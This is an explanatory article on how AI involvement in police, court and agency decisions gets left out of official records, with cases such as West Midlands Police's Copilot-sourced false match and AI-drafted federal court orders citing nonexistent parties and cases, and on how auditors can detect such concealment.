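# Concealed AI involvement in consequential decisions and how audits can detect it

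## What it means for a decision record to conceal AI involvement

When police forces, courts, employers, lenders and public agencies make decisions about people, they keep a decision record, the official written account of who decided, on what evidence and for what reasons. AI involvement is concealed when an AI system's output helped shape a decision but the record omits the system or credits its work to a person. Some officials do this on purpose, while others just never write the step down.

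Suppose a licensing officer deciding whether a taxi driver keeps a licence pastes the driver's file into a chatbot and gets back a one-page refusal with three reasons. The officer reads it, changes a phrase, signs it and files it. The filed decision opens "Having considered all the evidence, I find". On appeal, the driver's lawyer will attack the officer's reasoning, because nothing in the file suggests that the reasons came from anywhere else. A detective who takes a suspect's name from a face-matching program, or a loan officer who takes a score from a credit model, can leave the same kind of file.

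### The tools, and what an audit is

The chatbot in that example runs on a large language model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains to judges in England and Wales that such a model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. This method produces fluent prose on almost any subject, but it can also produce hallucinations, which are false statements, quotations or sources presented as real.

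A facial recognition search starts from a probe image, often a face cut from surveillance footage. In police practice, as *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) describes it, the software compares the probe with a gallery of photographs of known people and returns the most likely matches, and a person then compares the faces by eye. Accuracy in experiments is close to perfect when the photographs are good, but surveillance stills tend to be poor. According to the UK's National Physical Laboratory, NPL (2025), the operator can usually adjust how many top matches the search returns and how similar a face must be to be included. With a low similarity threshold, the software will return candidates even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery. Garvie (2023) reports that lists range from zero to hundreds of photographs, and that the officer who ran the search decides which of them, if any, is a likely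 match. Most agencies therefore treat the result as a lead, not as grounds for arrest.

A risk or credit score is a number that a program computes from data about a person to estimate how likely they are to, for example, miss payments or reoffend. The program bases this estimate on the outcomes of earlier people with similar data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the standard example of a partly automated decision, in which an AI system assesses a customer's credit and a bank employee decides whether the customer can borrow.

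An audit is a systematic check of whether an account of decisions is accurate and meets a stated standard, done by someone who did not make those decisions. A financial auditor compares the ledger with the bank statements. An auditor looking for AI use compares the decision record with other surviving evidence of how people worked, such as drafts, software logs, timestamps and testimony.

### Four steps from output to record

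When AI contributes to a decision, a tool produces output, a person adopts it, someone writes down reasons, and the institution assembles an official record. Evidence of the AI's role can be lost at any step after the first. If the person adopts a draft by pasting it into a memo, colleagues who later read the memo see no sign that a tool wrote it. Whoever writes the reasons may use stock phrases that describe a human weighing evidence. Whoever compiles the record may then leave out the working papers that show the tool was used.

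One American case shows all four. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal judge, McMahon (2026), reviewed the cancellation of more than 1,400 research and culture grants in April 2025. A staff member of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say, in no more than 120 characters, whether each one "relate[d] at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The staff member copied the answers into the spreadsheets of grants to cancel, under the heading "DEI Rationale". In the letters to grantees, DOGE staff gave other reasons, chiefly the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, and typed the acting chairman's signature underneath. The first official record that the government gave the court contained 27 documents, none of which showed any use of ChatGPT.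 The ChatGPT material appeared only after the judge ordered the government to complete the record, which added about 3,700 documents.

An outsider with only the letters would have had no reason to suspect that a language model was involved. Even with the 27 documents, an auditor could have learned only that something was missing, because none of them contained an explanation of how anyone had picked the grants.

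### The forms concealment takes

In the simplest form of concealment, the writer leaves out the AI tool and covers the step it performed with a general phrase. Every word of the record may still be true. In *Digital Parallel Construction*, a column for criminal defence lawyers, Resch warns of reports in which police "identified" a suspect "through investigative measures" and never explain how they got from a blurry image to a name.

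Substitution goes further, because the writer names a human source for something a machine supplied. Resch imagines a getaway car whose number plate is unreadable in the footage. An investigator runs the footage through enhancement software, which generates a readable plate, and police trace the owner. The report then describes an officer, "relying on training and experience", observing the plate. That sentence is false, and a defence expert could show this by playing the original video. A whole document can also be attributed to a person who didn't write it. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, mentions AI-generated court transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature.

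Denial is a false answer to a question, and the person giving it may believe it. An investigator who thinks of the enhancement program as ordinary video software can sincerely answer "no" to "Did you use AI?" Resch advises lawyers to ask instead which tools processed the material, in what order and with what settings. In the grants case, the false answer concerned the whole file. McMahon found that the court had received assurances that the original record was complete when it was not.

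Nominal review is harder to see as concealment because the record may openly mention the tool. The record is misleading if it claims that a person checked the tool's output when that person signed without examining it enough to change it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) coins its title word, modeled on "greenwashing", for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system look good. The paper's test is whether the human has any evident effect on the decisions.

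The design of the work can push reviewers towards that outcome without anyone intending it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a benefits tool called Avola. According to the tool's entry in a public register of algorithms, caseworkers make the final decision. A study participant pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which they make it. Caseworkers might be short of time, and those who depart from the tool's recommendation may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes a similar plan at Nevada's unemployment agency. A language model would draft the ruling on a benefits appeal, which the agency expected to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed with the draft would sign it, but one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the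 agency would then investigate the discrepancy. In both designs disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, so a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence that the tool was right.

A decision record may omit AI involvement because someone hid it, neglected to record it, or did not know about it. Some people hide AI use because admitting it would hurt them. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms where journalists used language models widely but were reluctant to discuss it, since colleagues might take it for laziness or weak editorial rigour. In cases of neglect, the form may have no box for AI, or an officer may regard a face search as only a lead and see no reason to record it. The person whose name is on the decision may also be unaware of the AI use. The acting chairman in the grants case testified to having had no idea that anyone had used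 ChatGPT and, when lawyers produced some of its rationales, agreed that they made no sense. These differences hardly matter to someone refused a licence or a loan, because the reasons on file are equally unreliable, but they matter a good deal for the remedy. Discipline may deter someone from hiding AI use, but it does not fix a form that has no box for it. An auditor who has only the finished document will rarely be able to tell why it omits the AI use.

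### Presence, influence and the duty to record

An auditor has to establish whether someone used an AI tool in making the decision, whether the outcome or the reasons would have differed without it, and whether anyone had a duty to record the AI's involvement. That duty depends on the rules of the place and the profession.

Proof that AI was used does not show how much it shaped the decision, though people often treat it as if it did. Ye gives the example of peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers before publication. One reviewer reads the paper, reaches a verdict, and has a language model smooth the wording. Another submits objections that a model generated and could not defend them if asked. Software that detects AI-written text might well flag both reviews, although the model supplied the judgment only in the second. A model can also have a large influence that leaves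 nothing in the text to detect, as when it suggests the central angle or the criteria to apply and a person then writes every sentence unaided.

Whether AI influenced a decision depends on what would have happened without it, and even a full paper trail may not settle that. Nobody in the grants case disputes that DOGE used ChatGPT, but it is unclear how many of the cancelled grants would have survived if ChatGPT had answered "No". The cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants awarded under the previous administration survived. The acting chairman described the aim as "a clean slate", and McMahon lists ChatGPT's rationales as one means of selection alongside keyword searches and the mere fact that a grant dated from the Biden years. ChatGPT's influence on the reasons given for the cancellations is much easier to show, at least for those in the spreadsheets, because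 ChatGPT wrote them.

The duty to record AI use varies even between courts. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, judges in England and Wales do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, whereas the State Bar of Texas' *Responsible AI Use for Judges* cautions that local rules may require disclosure. An auditor can therefore find that AI influenced a decision and still have no breach to report.

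### Laundering, or the signer's own work

Critics call the practice laundering because it passes something of doubtful origin through a respectable channel to make it look clean. Resch speaks of "evidence laundering" when police use an opaque tool to find admissible evidence and then hide the tool, and of "narrative laundering" when the wording of a report hides the gap. The word also has an older use, in which people hide their own responsibility behind a technology instead of hiding the technology's role. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) defines "agency laundering" as escaping the demand to account for one's own choices by handing part of the work to a technology or a process. The government did both in the grants case. Its first record did not mention ChatGPT, and later, according to Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense*,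 a law firm's commentary, it suggested that any unconstitutional sorting had been ChatGPT's doing, an excuse the judge rejected.

Others do not regard adopting an AI draft as laundering, because they think a draft becomes the work of the person who adopts it, whoever or whatever wrote it. Judges have long signed opinions that clerks drafted. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary takes a similar view of AI, holding that judges are personally responsible for what goes out in their name and that a language model can be a useful secondary tool. Pasquale cites a partial defence of rubber-stamping by the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argues that it can be a sensible way for overloaded officials to reach decent decisions without using too many resources.

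Pasquale rejects the comparison with a clerk on two grounds. The first is that a clerk reasons about a world the clerk has lived in, while a language model only predicts words. This depends on a contested view of what language models do. The second, that some decisions require the decision-maker's own mind, is stronger because it would hold however good the models became. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, judges held that a minister with a statutory duty to consider people's representations had to know what they said and could not rely on a summary instead. No AI wrote that summary, and the objection applies equally to an assistant's memo.

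The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Under the English guidance, judges need not describe their preparatory work, but they must always read the underlying documents. The defence of the adopted draft therefore covers only a signer who has read them, and a signature cannot prove that. Samaha, again according to Pasquale, doubts that "thoughtfulness audits" could settle the question cheaply, because rubber-stamping is hard to define and harder to verify.

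Auditors must therefore look beyond the signature. They can ask decision-makers what they used, in surveys or under oath, though the answers depend on candour and memory. They can examine the text for signs of machine drafting, which are better evidence that AI was used than that it influenced the decision. Patterns across many decisions may reveal more about influence. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests looking for officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them, or who never overrule the system. Compliance checks compare what an institution disclosed with what the rules required. Logs and drafts are the most direct evidence of how a decision was made, provided that someone kept them and the decision-maker did not do the work on a private phone.

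## Police investigations that left AI out of the record

In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended barring supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a Europa League football match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of officials, police and others that advises on safety at sports grounds, adopted the recommendation on 16 October. Some of the material in the police file had come from a chatbot. The force admitted this only in January 2026, after its chief constable had twice denied it to MPs.

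### The match that never took place

Craig Guildford, the chief constable at the time, eventually set out the dates in a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee. According to Guildford (2026), the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on a large language model, on 5 September 2025 to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The manager emailed the results that day to the silver commander, the officer responsible for tactics, who added them to the operational plan. On 17 September the manager presented them at the first meeting of the senior command. The force's records now listed a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023.

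Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, pointed out to the committee on 1 December that no such match took place, according to UK Parliament's transcript of the hearing. West Ham had played Olympiacos of Greece on the day of the supposed match. Maccabi had played at Chelsea and at Stoke, so the police there should have had reports on how the fans behaved, but Guildford confirmed that the force had not asked the police in either place.

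The false match reached the Safety Advisory Group in a written report dated 23 October, a week after the group had settled on the ban, but other AI material had arrived earlier. On 9 October the group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale. The gold commander, who had overall charge of the operation, replied the next day with a letter that made claims about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. It described people being thrown into the river and disorder "targeted towards Muslim communities". The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that some of the information in the letter came from an AI search, but does not specify which claims.

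Dutch police gave a different account to the chief inspector of constabulary, who was reviewing the affair for the Home Secretary. Cooke (2026) reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that they knew of one person who had gone into the water, a Maccabi supporter whom members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown into a canal.

### How the AI use came to light

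At the December hearing, Guildford admitted that the West Ham reference was wrong and blamed "social media scraping". Paul Kohler, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the force had done an AI search and "whacked" the result into the document. Guildford answered, "No, not at all."

The explanation had changed by the second hearing, on 6 January 2026. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford told MPs that an officer had found nothing in the national football policing system and had "basically googled" the last fixture. "We do not use AI," he said. The committee's chair, Karen Bradley, asked whether the officer had used the AI function on Google, and Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable beside him, also said the force had not used AI.

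Cooke's team at the inspectorate examined about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews. Guildford told the team that the force had used no AI tools in preparing the report, but another interviewee from the force said "in clear terms" that the West Ham match came from a Copilot search, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford says he learned this on Friday 9 January, when the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate. He wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence, and both his letter and Cooke's findings became public two days later.

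Cooke gives no date for the interview, so it is unclear whether the inspectors or the force's own staff found out first. The Home Affairs Committee understood that staff had disclosed the AI use internally by 6 January, the day Guildford denied it for the second time. It accepted that nobody had told him and that he had not meant to mislead MPs, but it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" because he had not checked after being asked directly five weeks before that denial. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which would have given those involved a reason to keep quiet.

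A person's account therefore exposed the AI use. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone ran AI-text detection software on the report or found the search in a Copilot log. The false match did lead people to suspect AI. Kohler asked about it on 1 December, and others publicly alleged its use in the following weeks. But the error alone could not have proved that AI was used, because a careless person copying from a bad website could have made the same mistake.

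Another figure in the report shows how unreliable such guesses can be. The force wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200. A reader who already suspected AI might well have blamed Copilot for that too. Guildford said the figure was the silver commander's estimate of how many officers several days of disorder would need. The Dutch commanders suggested to Cooke that it might have come from a conversation in which they told the force they understood 5,000 officers had been deployed in Paris for a match involving Israel's national team.

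### Copilot's influence on the ban

Copilot's effect on the decision is harder to establish. Guildford argued that the West Ham sentence had "no material impact", and the dates partly support him. When the intelligence manager briefed the commanders on 17 September, the force was still planning to admit the away fans. It changed its position after an online meeting with Dutch commanders on 1 October, which the senior officers later called the tipping point. The force did not mention the West Ham match in its oral briefings to the Safety Advisory Group on 7 and 16 October, and the group received the claim in writing only after the ban.

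Some of the AI-derived claims about Amsterdam, however, were in the letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, and concerned the events on which the force based its case. Cooke observes that the inaccuracies in the force's written material would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, even though the oral briefing on 16 October did not repeat them. The group's chair also intended to use the later report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the West Ham match could have affected that reconsideration.

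Nobody can now compare the Copilot material with everything the Dutch police said on 1 October, because the meeting was not recorded and the officer who attended disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email on 9 October. Cooke found that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment, and that some of the material in the written report had never passed through the force's intelligence unit. This failure of checking would have let in a false claim from any source. In this case the claim came from an AI system, and the report contained nothing that would have given the advisory group reason to treat it with suspicion.

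The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that she no longer had confidence in the chief constable, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, and he had retired by 16 January. His acting successor, Scott Green, suspended Copilot across the force. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Green told a scrutiny meeting that it would stay off until there were guidelines for its use.

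The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, opened an investigation on 19 January. IOPC (2026) announced that the force had referred a senior officer and a staff member over the use of AI. In its August update, the IOPC named Guildford as one of five people under investigation. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC sees an indication that the staff member, Guildford and one senior officer may have committed gross misconduct, but stresses that its notices do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

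### Face searches in American arrest reports

Police in the United States have left AI out of the record in ordinary criminal cases, and on a much larger scale. The Washington Post investigated police use of facial recognition for about a year, using public-records requests and dozens of interviews. Its first story, published in October 2024, drew on records that departments in 15 states provided from more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which they had used the software. Reporters compared those records with arrest reports and interviewed people police had arrested.

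The arrest reports alone would have revealed little about the use of facial recognition. Officers wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means", or credited the identification to a witness or a colleague. In Pflugerville, Texas, a report on a shop theft attributed the suspect's name to "investigative databases". The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, told its officers to leave facial recognition out of written reports. When a department gives such an instruction, an auditor who interviews only the officer who omitted the search will miss the cause of the omission.

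The figure of 1,000 investigations comes from departments that kept records and were willing to release them, so it is not an estimate of how often American police conceal face searches. Departments that keep no records could conceal searches more or less often, and nobody can find out which through a records request.

The newspaper's summary of its series, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, reports that at least 15 departments in 12 states arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the departments' own rules requiring officers to corroborate an AI lead. The reporters found usable detail on this point at 23 departments, so 15 is a large share of that group, but not a national rate. The series also found that police in Austin and San Francisco got around local bans by quietly asking neighbouring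 agencies to run searches for them. Such a search may leave no trace in the arresting department's files.

### Why a line-up adds less than it seems to

Officers often "confirmed" a facial recognition match by comparing the two faces themselves or by showing a witness a photo line-up. A typical American line-up has six photographs, one of the suspect and five of people who fit the general description. If the witness picks the suspect, officers can truthfully report that an eyewitness identified the culprit, and the face search no longer seems necessary to mention.

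But the software selected the suspect because of a resemblance to the person in the footage. If the match is wrong, the innocent suspect is still likely to look more like the culprit than the other five people in the photo lineup do. The witness is then drawn to the same resemblance that caused the false match. An officer who compares the photographs by eye has the same problem, and also knows whom the software selected.

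A example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the suspect is the culprit, and that a witness picks the real culprit 60 per cent of the time. If police found the suspect in a way unrelated to appearance, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. A positive identification would then raise the chance of guilt to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86 per cent. If police used a face search, an innocent suspect might be a lookalike whom the witness would pick 40 per cent of the time. The same identification would then raise the chance of guilt to only 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60 per cent. A jury that doesn't know about the search will tend to give the identification the weight it would have in the first case, when it deserves a weight closer to that in the second.

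Independent evidence would have to come from something other than the face, such as phone location data, fingerprints, stolen goods in the suspect's home or a payment record at the scene. An alibi check could also clear a misidentified person before an arrest. According to the Online Journalism Awards summary, St. Louis police wrongly arrested Chris Gatlin after a face search and a botched investigation. Gatlin spent 16 months in detention and is one of at least eight people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after facial recognition identified them.

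### Parallel construction and the duty to disclose

In parallel construction, investigators learn something from one source and then rebuild the case from another to avoid naming the first. The term became widely known in 2013, when Reuters reported on a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration that passed on tips from wiretaps and informants. Agents who received a tip might arrange for local police to find a reason to stop a particular vehicle, and the official account would then begin with the traffic stop.

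A line-up can also conceal the use of a face search. The police report begins with the witness, so the defence has no reason to ask how the suspect's photograph came to be shown to that witness. Detectives can properly gather a second source of evidence, but it is misleading to present it as the first, particularly when, as with the line-up, it isn't really separate from the search.

In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. Favourable evidence includes anything that would help to discredit a prosecution witness. Under later decisions, evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. The duty to disclose covers evidence known only to the police, so prosecutors can breach it even when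 a detective hasn't told them the evidence exists.

Lawyers disagree about whether a face search counts as evidence favourable to the defence, since it appears to point to the defendant. Defence lawyers argue that the details of the search may help their case, because the software might have returned other plausible candidates, ranked the defendant low, or worked from a photograph that an analyst had edited. Prosecutors reply that they do not rely on the search at trial and that a witness has identified the defendant anyway.

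In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court ruled against a defendant who wanted to see the other photographs that the police's face search software had returned. Police had photographed a man selling crack cocaine, used the software to identify him, and charged Willie Lynch. The court held that Lynch had not shown that the other photographs would have changed the verdict, partly because he could not show that any of the other people resembled the dealer. This would have been hard to show without the photographs. The court also noted that the jurors had been able to compare Lynch with the dealer's picture themselves.

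New Jersey's appeals court was more generous to the defendant in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After a shop robbery, a state intelligence centre looked for a match to a still from the security footage and found none. Detectives then sent footage to the New York Police Department, where an analyst identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him from photo line-ups. The court ordered the state to hand over information about the software, its error rates, the images and the analyst's work. It reasoned that the defence needed these to test the identification and to argue that the police had investigated badly. Unlike in *Lynch*, the defendant gets the material before having to prove what it would have shown.

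Police can also leave AI out of the record earlier, when they apply for a search warrant. The judge relies on a sworn police statement, and no defence lawyer is involved. In a Cleveland murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert, officers sent surveillance images to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview AI, a face search engine built on photographs from the internet. The results carried a warning that they were not to be treated as evidence in court. The officers' sworn statement did not mention the face search. In January 2025 the trial judge threw out what police had found under the warrant, including a gun. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that they could not continue the case without that evidence. The trial judge's ruling binds no other court, so it is useful here mainly as an example of an omission that surfaced through a defence challenge after charges.

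### The case for treating a match as a lead

Police have a reasonable argument for leaving a face search out of an arrest report. Detectives get names from anonymous callers, informants, social media and colleagues' hunches, and most of these never reach a jury. They use a name only to decide where to look. If they find the stolen goods in the suspect's flat, it hardly matters whether the name came from a neighbour or a computer. Mentioning the software might hurt the defendant, because jurors could treat a "match" like a DNA result. Detailed disclosure can also expose people in the photo database who had nothing to do with the crime, and help criminals avoid detection.

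Speaking to MPs about the West Midlands case, O'Hara said that open-source research is accepted good practice in planning for public order and that a force will always gather some material that turns out to be wrong.

This argument is sound as long as police treat the result like any other unverified tip. The 15 departments that made arrests without independent evidence did not treat it that way. The search had become the main reason for the arrest, whatever the policy called it. In Birmingham too, an unverified search result passed from an email into a plan and then into a formal report without anyone checking it.

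Calling a match a lead does not settle whether police should record it. A detective can keep a tip out of the trial and still note it in the case file, where a supervisor can see it and a prosecutor can decide whether the defence is entitled to it. Limited disclosure of this kind would meet most police concerns, because a judge can restrict who sees the names of innocent candidates and can tell jurors how little a match proves. Limited disclosure would not satisfy people who think police should not use the software at all, but that is a separate argument.

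### Enhanced images and machine-written reports

AI can also alter the evidence itself. In *State v. Puloka*, a murder case in Washington state, a judge in 2024 refused to admit phone video that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The prosecution's expert showed that the program had added and changed detail when compared with the original. The defence had offered the video openly, so this was not a case of police concealment. The problem was detectable because the parties knew about the enhancement and still had the original. If only the sharpened copy had survived in the file, with no note of the processing, neither expert would have had much to compare.

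AI can also write the account of an incident. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote she described body-camera footage of an agent who gave ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images, and asked it to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report. Such a report should explain what the agent saw and why force seemed necessary, but ChatGPT had only the sentence and images to work from.

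Ellis wrote that this use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the video. She was right to present the second point only as a possibility, because agents have also written inaccurate reports without help from software. The agent used a general chatbot, not one of the products that companies now sell to police for drafting reports. If the agent's camera had not been running, the report would have passed as the agent's own recollection.

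## Court orders drafted with AI and issued under a judge's name

Court orders get a closer reading than most police reports because the losing side's lawyers, who know the case file well, go through them within days, looking for grounds to challenge them. On 22 July 2025, lawyers in two unrelated cases, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, told federal judges that their rulings contained quotations and other material with no source. Neither judge said publicly that AI was involved until a Senate committee asked three months later.

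### The Mississippi restraining order

Teachers, students, parents and organisations in Mississippi sued to stop House Bill 1193, a 2025 state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate granted them a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law while the court hears arguments.

Much of the order was false. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists eleven plaintiffs named in the order who had never joined the case, among them the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, and two defendants whom nobody had sued. Wingate's order also quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", phrases that appear nowhere in the act, and relied on declarations (written statements of evidence)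 from four people who do not appear in the court's file. It stated, without any evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. That last error is worse than a wrong name because a court is supposed to grant such an order only to prevent imminent harm that it could not put right later, and the cancellations would have been evidence of harm.

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not oppose a correction. Wingate replaced the order the next day. According to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, the new version was stamped as filed on 20 July, although the judge had signed it on 22 July. The original disappeared from the docket, the public list of filings in a case. When the state asked the court to post both versions, Wingate refused,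 citing a rule that lets judges correct "clerical mistakes", and wrote that no further explanation was warranted.

The corrected order also cited an invented case, a 1974 appeals decision called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which Mississippi Today reporters looked for in July 2025 and could not find. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, printed the full citation and noted that no such case seemed to exist at that volume and page either. Christina Frohock, a law professor who studies the dangers of AI for the courts, told Mississippi Today that such errors often reveal that a lawyer has used AI, but she hesitated to say that AI had caused these. At that point, nobody outside the judge's chambers had better evidence of AI use than the errors.

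### What the judge told the Senate

On 6 October Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. Grassley (2025) asked Wingate which AI tools the chambers had used and how, who had checked the draft, what had caused each error, and why the original order was no longer public. He also drew a comparison with another case assigned to Wingate, in which a magistrate judge had recently ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how non-existent authorities had got into a brief.

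In an unsworn letter of 21 October, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers to questions, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Wingate said that someone then posted an early draft that had skipped the usual review, and that the judge removed it so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it by mistake. According to the letter, the docket noted the replacement and the clerk's office would keep a copy. Wingate added that "clerical" had meant a failure to confirm facts, not an error in the legal reasoning.

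The letter is good evidence that the clerk used AI, since Wingate had every reason not to say so, but it is much weaker evidence of what went wrong. If the only mistake was issuing the wrong draft, the replacement should have been free of errors, but it still cited *Cousins*, a case the letter does not mention. It is also unclear how a summary of the docket would produce plaintiffs who were not on it. Wingate quoted no prompt and no output from Perplexity, so nobody outside the chambers can tell which sentences the tool wrote.

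### The appeal

In August 2025 Wingate had also granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final judgment. The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and asked for a different judge.

At the hearing on 31 August 2026, the lawyers and judges argued about whether AI had influenced the decision. Judge Jerry Smith asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, whether relying on false AI information was a serious matter. McDuff agreed that it was, but added that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, a judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. McDuff was in effect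 asking for proof that AI had changed the outcome, while the judge wanted proof that it hadn't. Neither could be proved without the clerk's prompts and drafts, so the answer depended on who carried the burden of proof.

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and reassigned the case to another judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Smith's opinion condemned "extraordinarily grave errors" and found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, so the ruling does not rest on the AI errors alone. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Catharina Haynes, one of the three judges, joined only the final paragraph, which cancels the injunction and reassigns the case, so only Smith and one colleague endorsed the harsher language. In a passage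 Arrington quotes, Smith accuses the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law to suit a policy agenda. Although the remark is a jibe, the panel could not tell whether the reasoning it was reviewing came from the judge or the AI.

The appeals judges could read the original order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. Smith wrote that the court was "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" that they had. The order was not strictly lost, since Wingate had pointed out the same exhibit to the Senate and the clerk's office was also supposed to have a copy. But the court meant to leave only the corrected order and a docket entry saying that it replaced another in public view. A reader who relied on those would have found one bad citation and none of the false parties, quotations or witnesses. An auditor of court records should ask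 the parties what they downloaded and when, and compare those copies with what the court now shows.

### An intern's research in New Jersey

In the New Jersey case, investors brought a class action accusing CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading them. Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss it on 30 June 2025. On 22 July, the company's lawyers wrote to him with a list of errors in his decision. Grassley (2025), in the letter to Neals, repeats the main ones: two quotations that the defendants had never been accused of making, quotations from earlier decisions that did not contain them, and cases for which the judge reported the opposite of the actual outcome. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* notes that the lawyers' letter did not mention AI. Lawyers who will appear before the same judge again have good reason to describe his mistakes without suggesting what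 caused them.

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day as "entered in error", but it had been public for 23 days. Wu, in *Federal judges using AI filed court orders with false quotes, fake names*, reports that someone had already submitted it as supporting authority in a second class action, where the defendants also challenged it. Withdrawing an opinion from one docket does not remove copies filed in other cases, and a judge in the second case who trusted it would have repeated the invented quotations even without using AI.

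In August Neals issued a new opinion with the same result. Grassley complained that it did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals (2025) quoted a footnote in it about a "preliminary draft opinion" that the court had issued inadvertently. The footnote does not mention AI, so a reader of the final opinion would still take the episode for a filing mistake. Neals explained in the same letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. This violated a chambers policy that Neals had only given orally and that is now in writing.

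The two judges' letters, written a day apart, share so much wording that they should not count as independent accounts of how such errors happen. Both include the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed", and other passages match almost word for word. Both judges wrote to the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which forwarded the letters to Grassley. Shared advice would explain the overlap, though neither judge mentions any.

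Both judges also disclosed that their citation-checking software has AI built in. Neals distinguishes such tools, which a researcher can hardly avoid, from generative AI that drafts text. That distinction seems sensible, but a general question about whether chambers "used AI" would miss it, because almost any chambers with a modern legal database would have to say yes. This is another reason to ask about particular tools, as Resch advises.

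Both judges reached the same result the second time, Neals in the new opinion and Wingate in the corrected order and again in the injunction. This is only weak evidence that the false material didn't affect who won, because a judge who has already ruled in public isn't starting afresh, and Wingate's corrected order in Mississippi still relied on a case that did not exist.

### Orders that a party's lawyer wrote

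AI-written text can also end up in a court order when nobody at the court has used AI. In many American state courts, judges save time by announcing a decision and asking the winning side's lawyer to draft the written order, or by having each side submit a draft and signing one. The Supreme Court criticised the wholesale copying of such drafts in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), but held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the court's findings.

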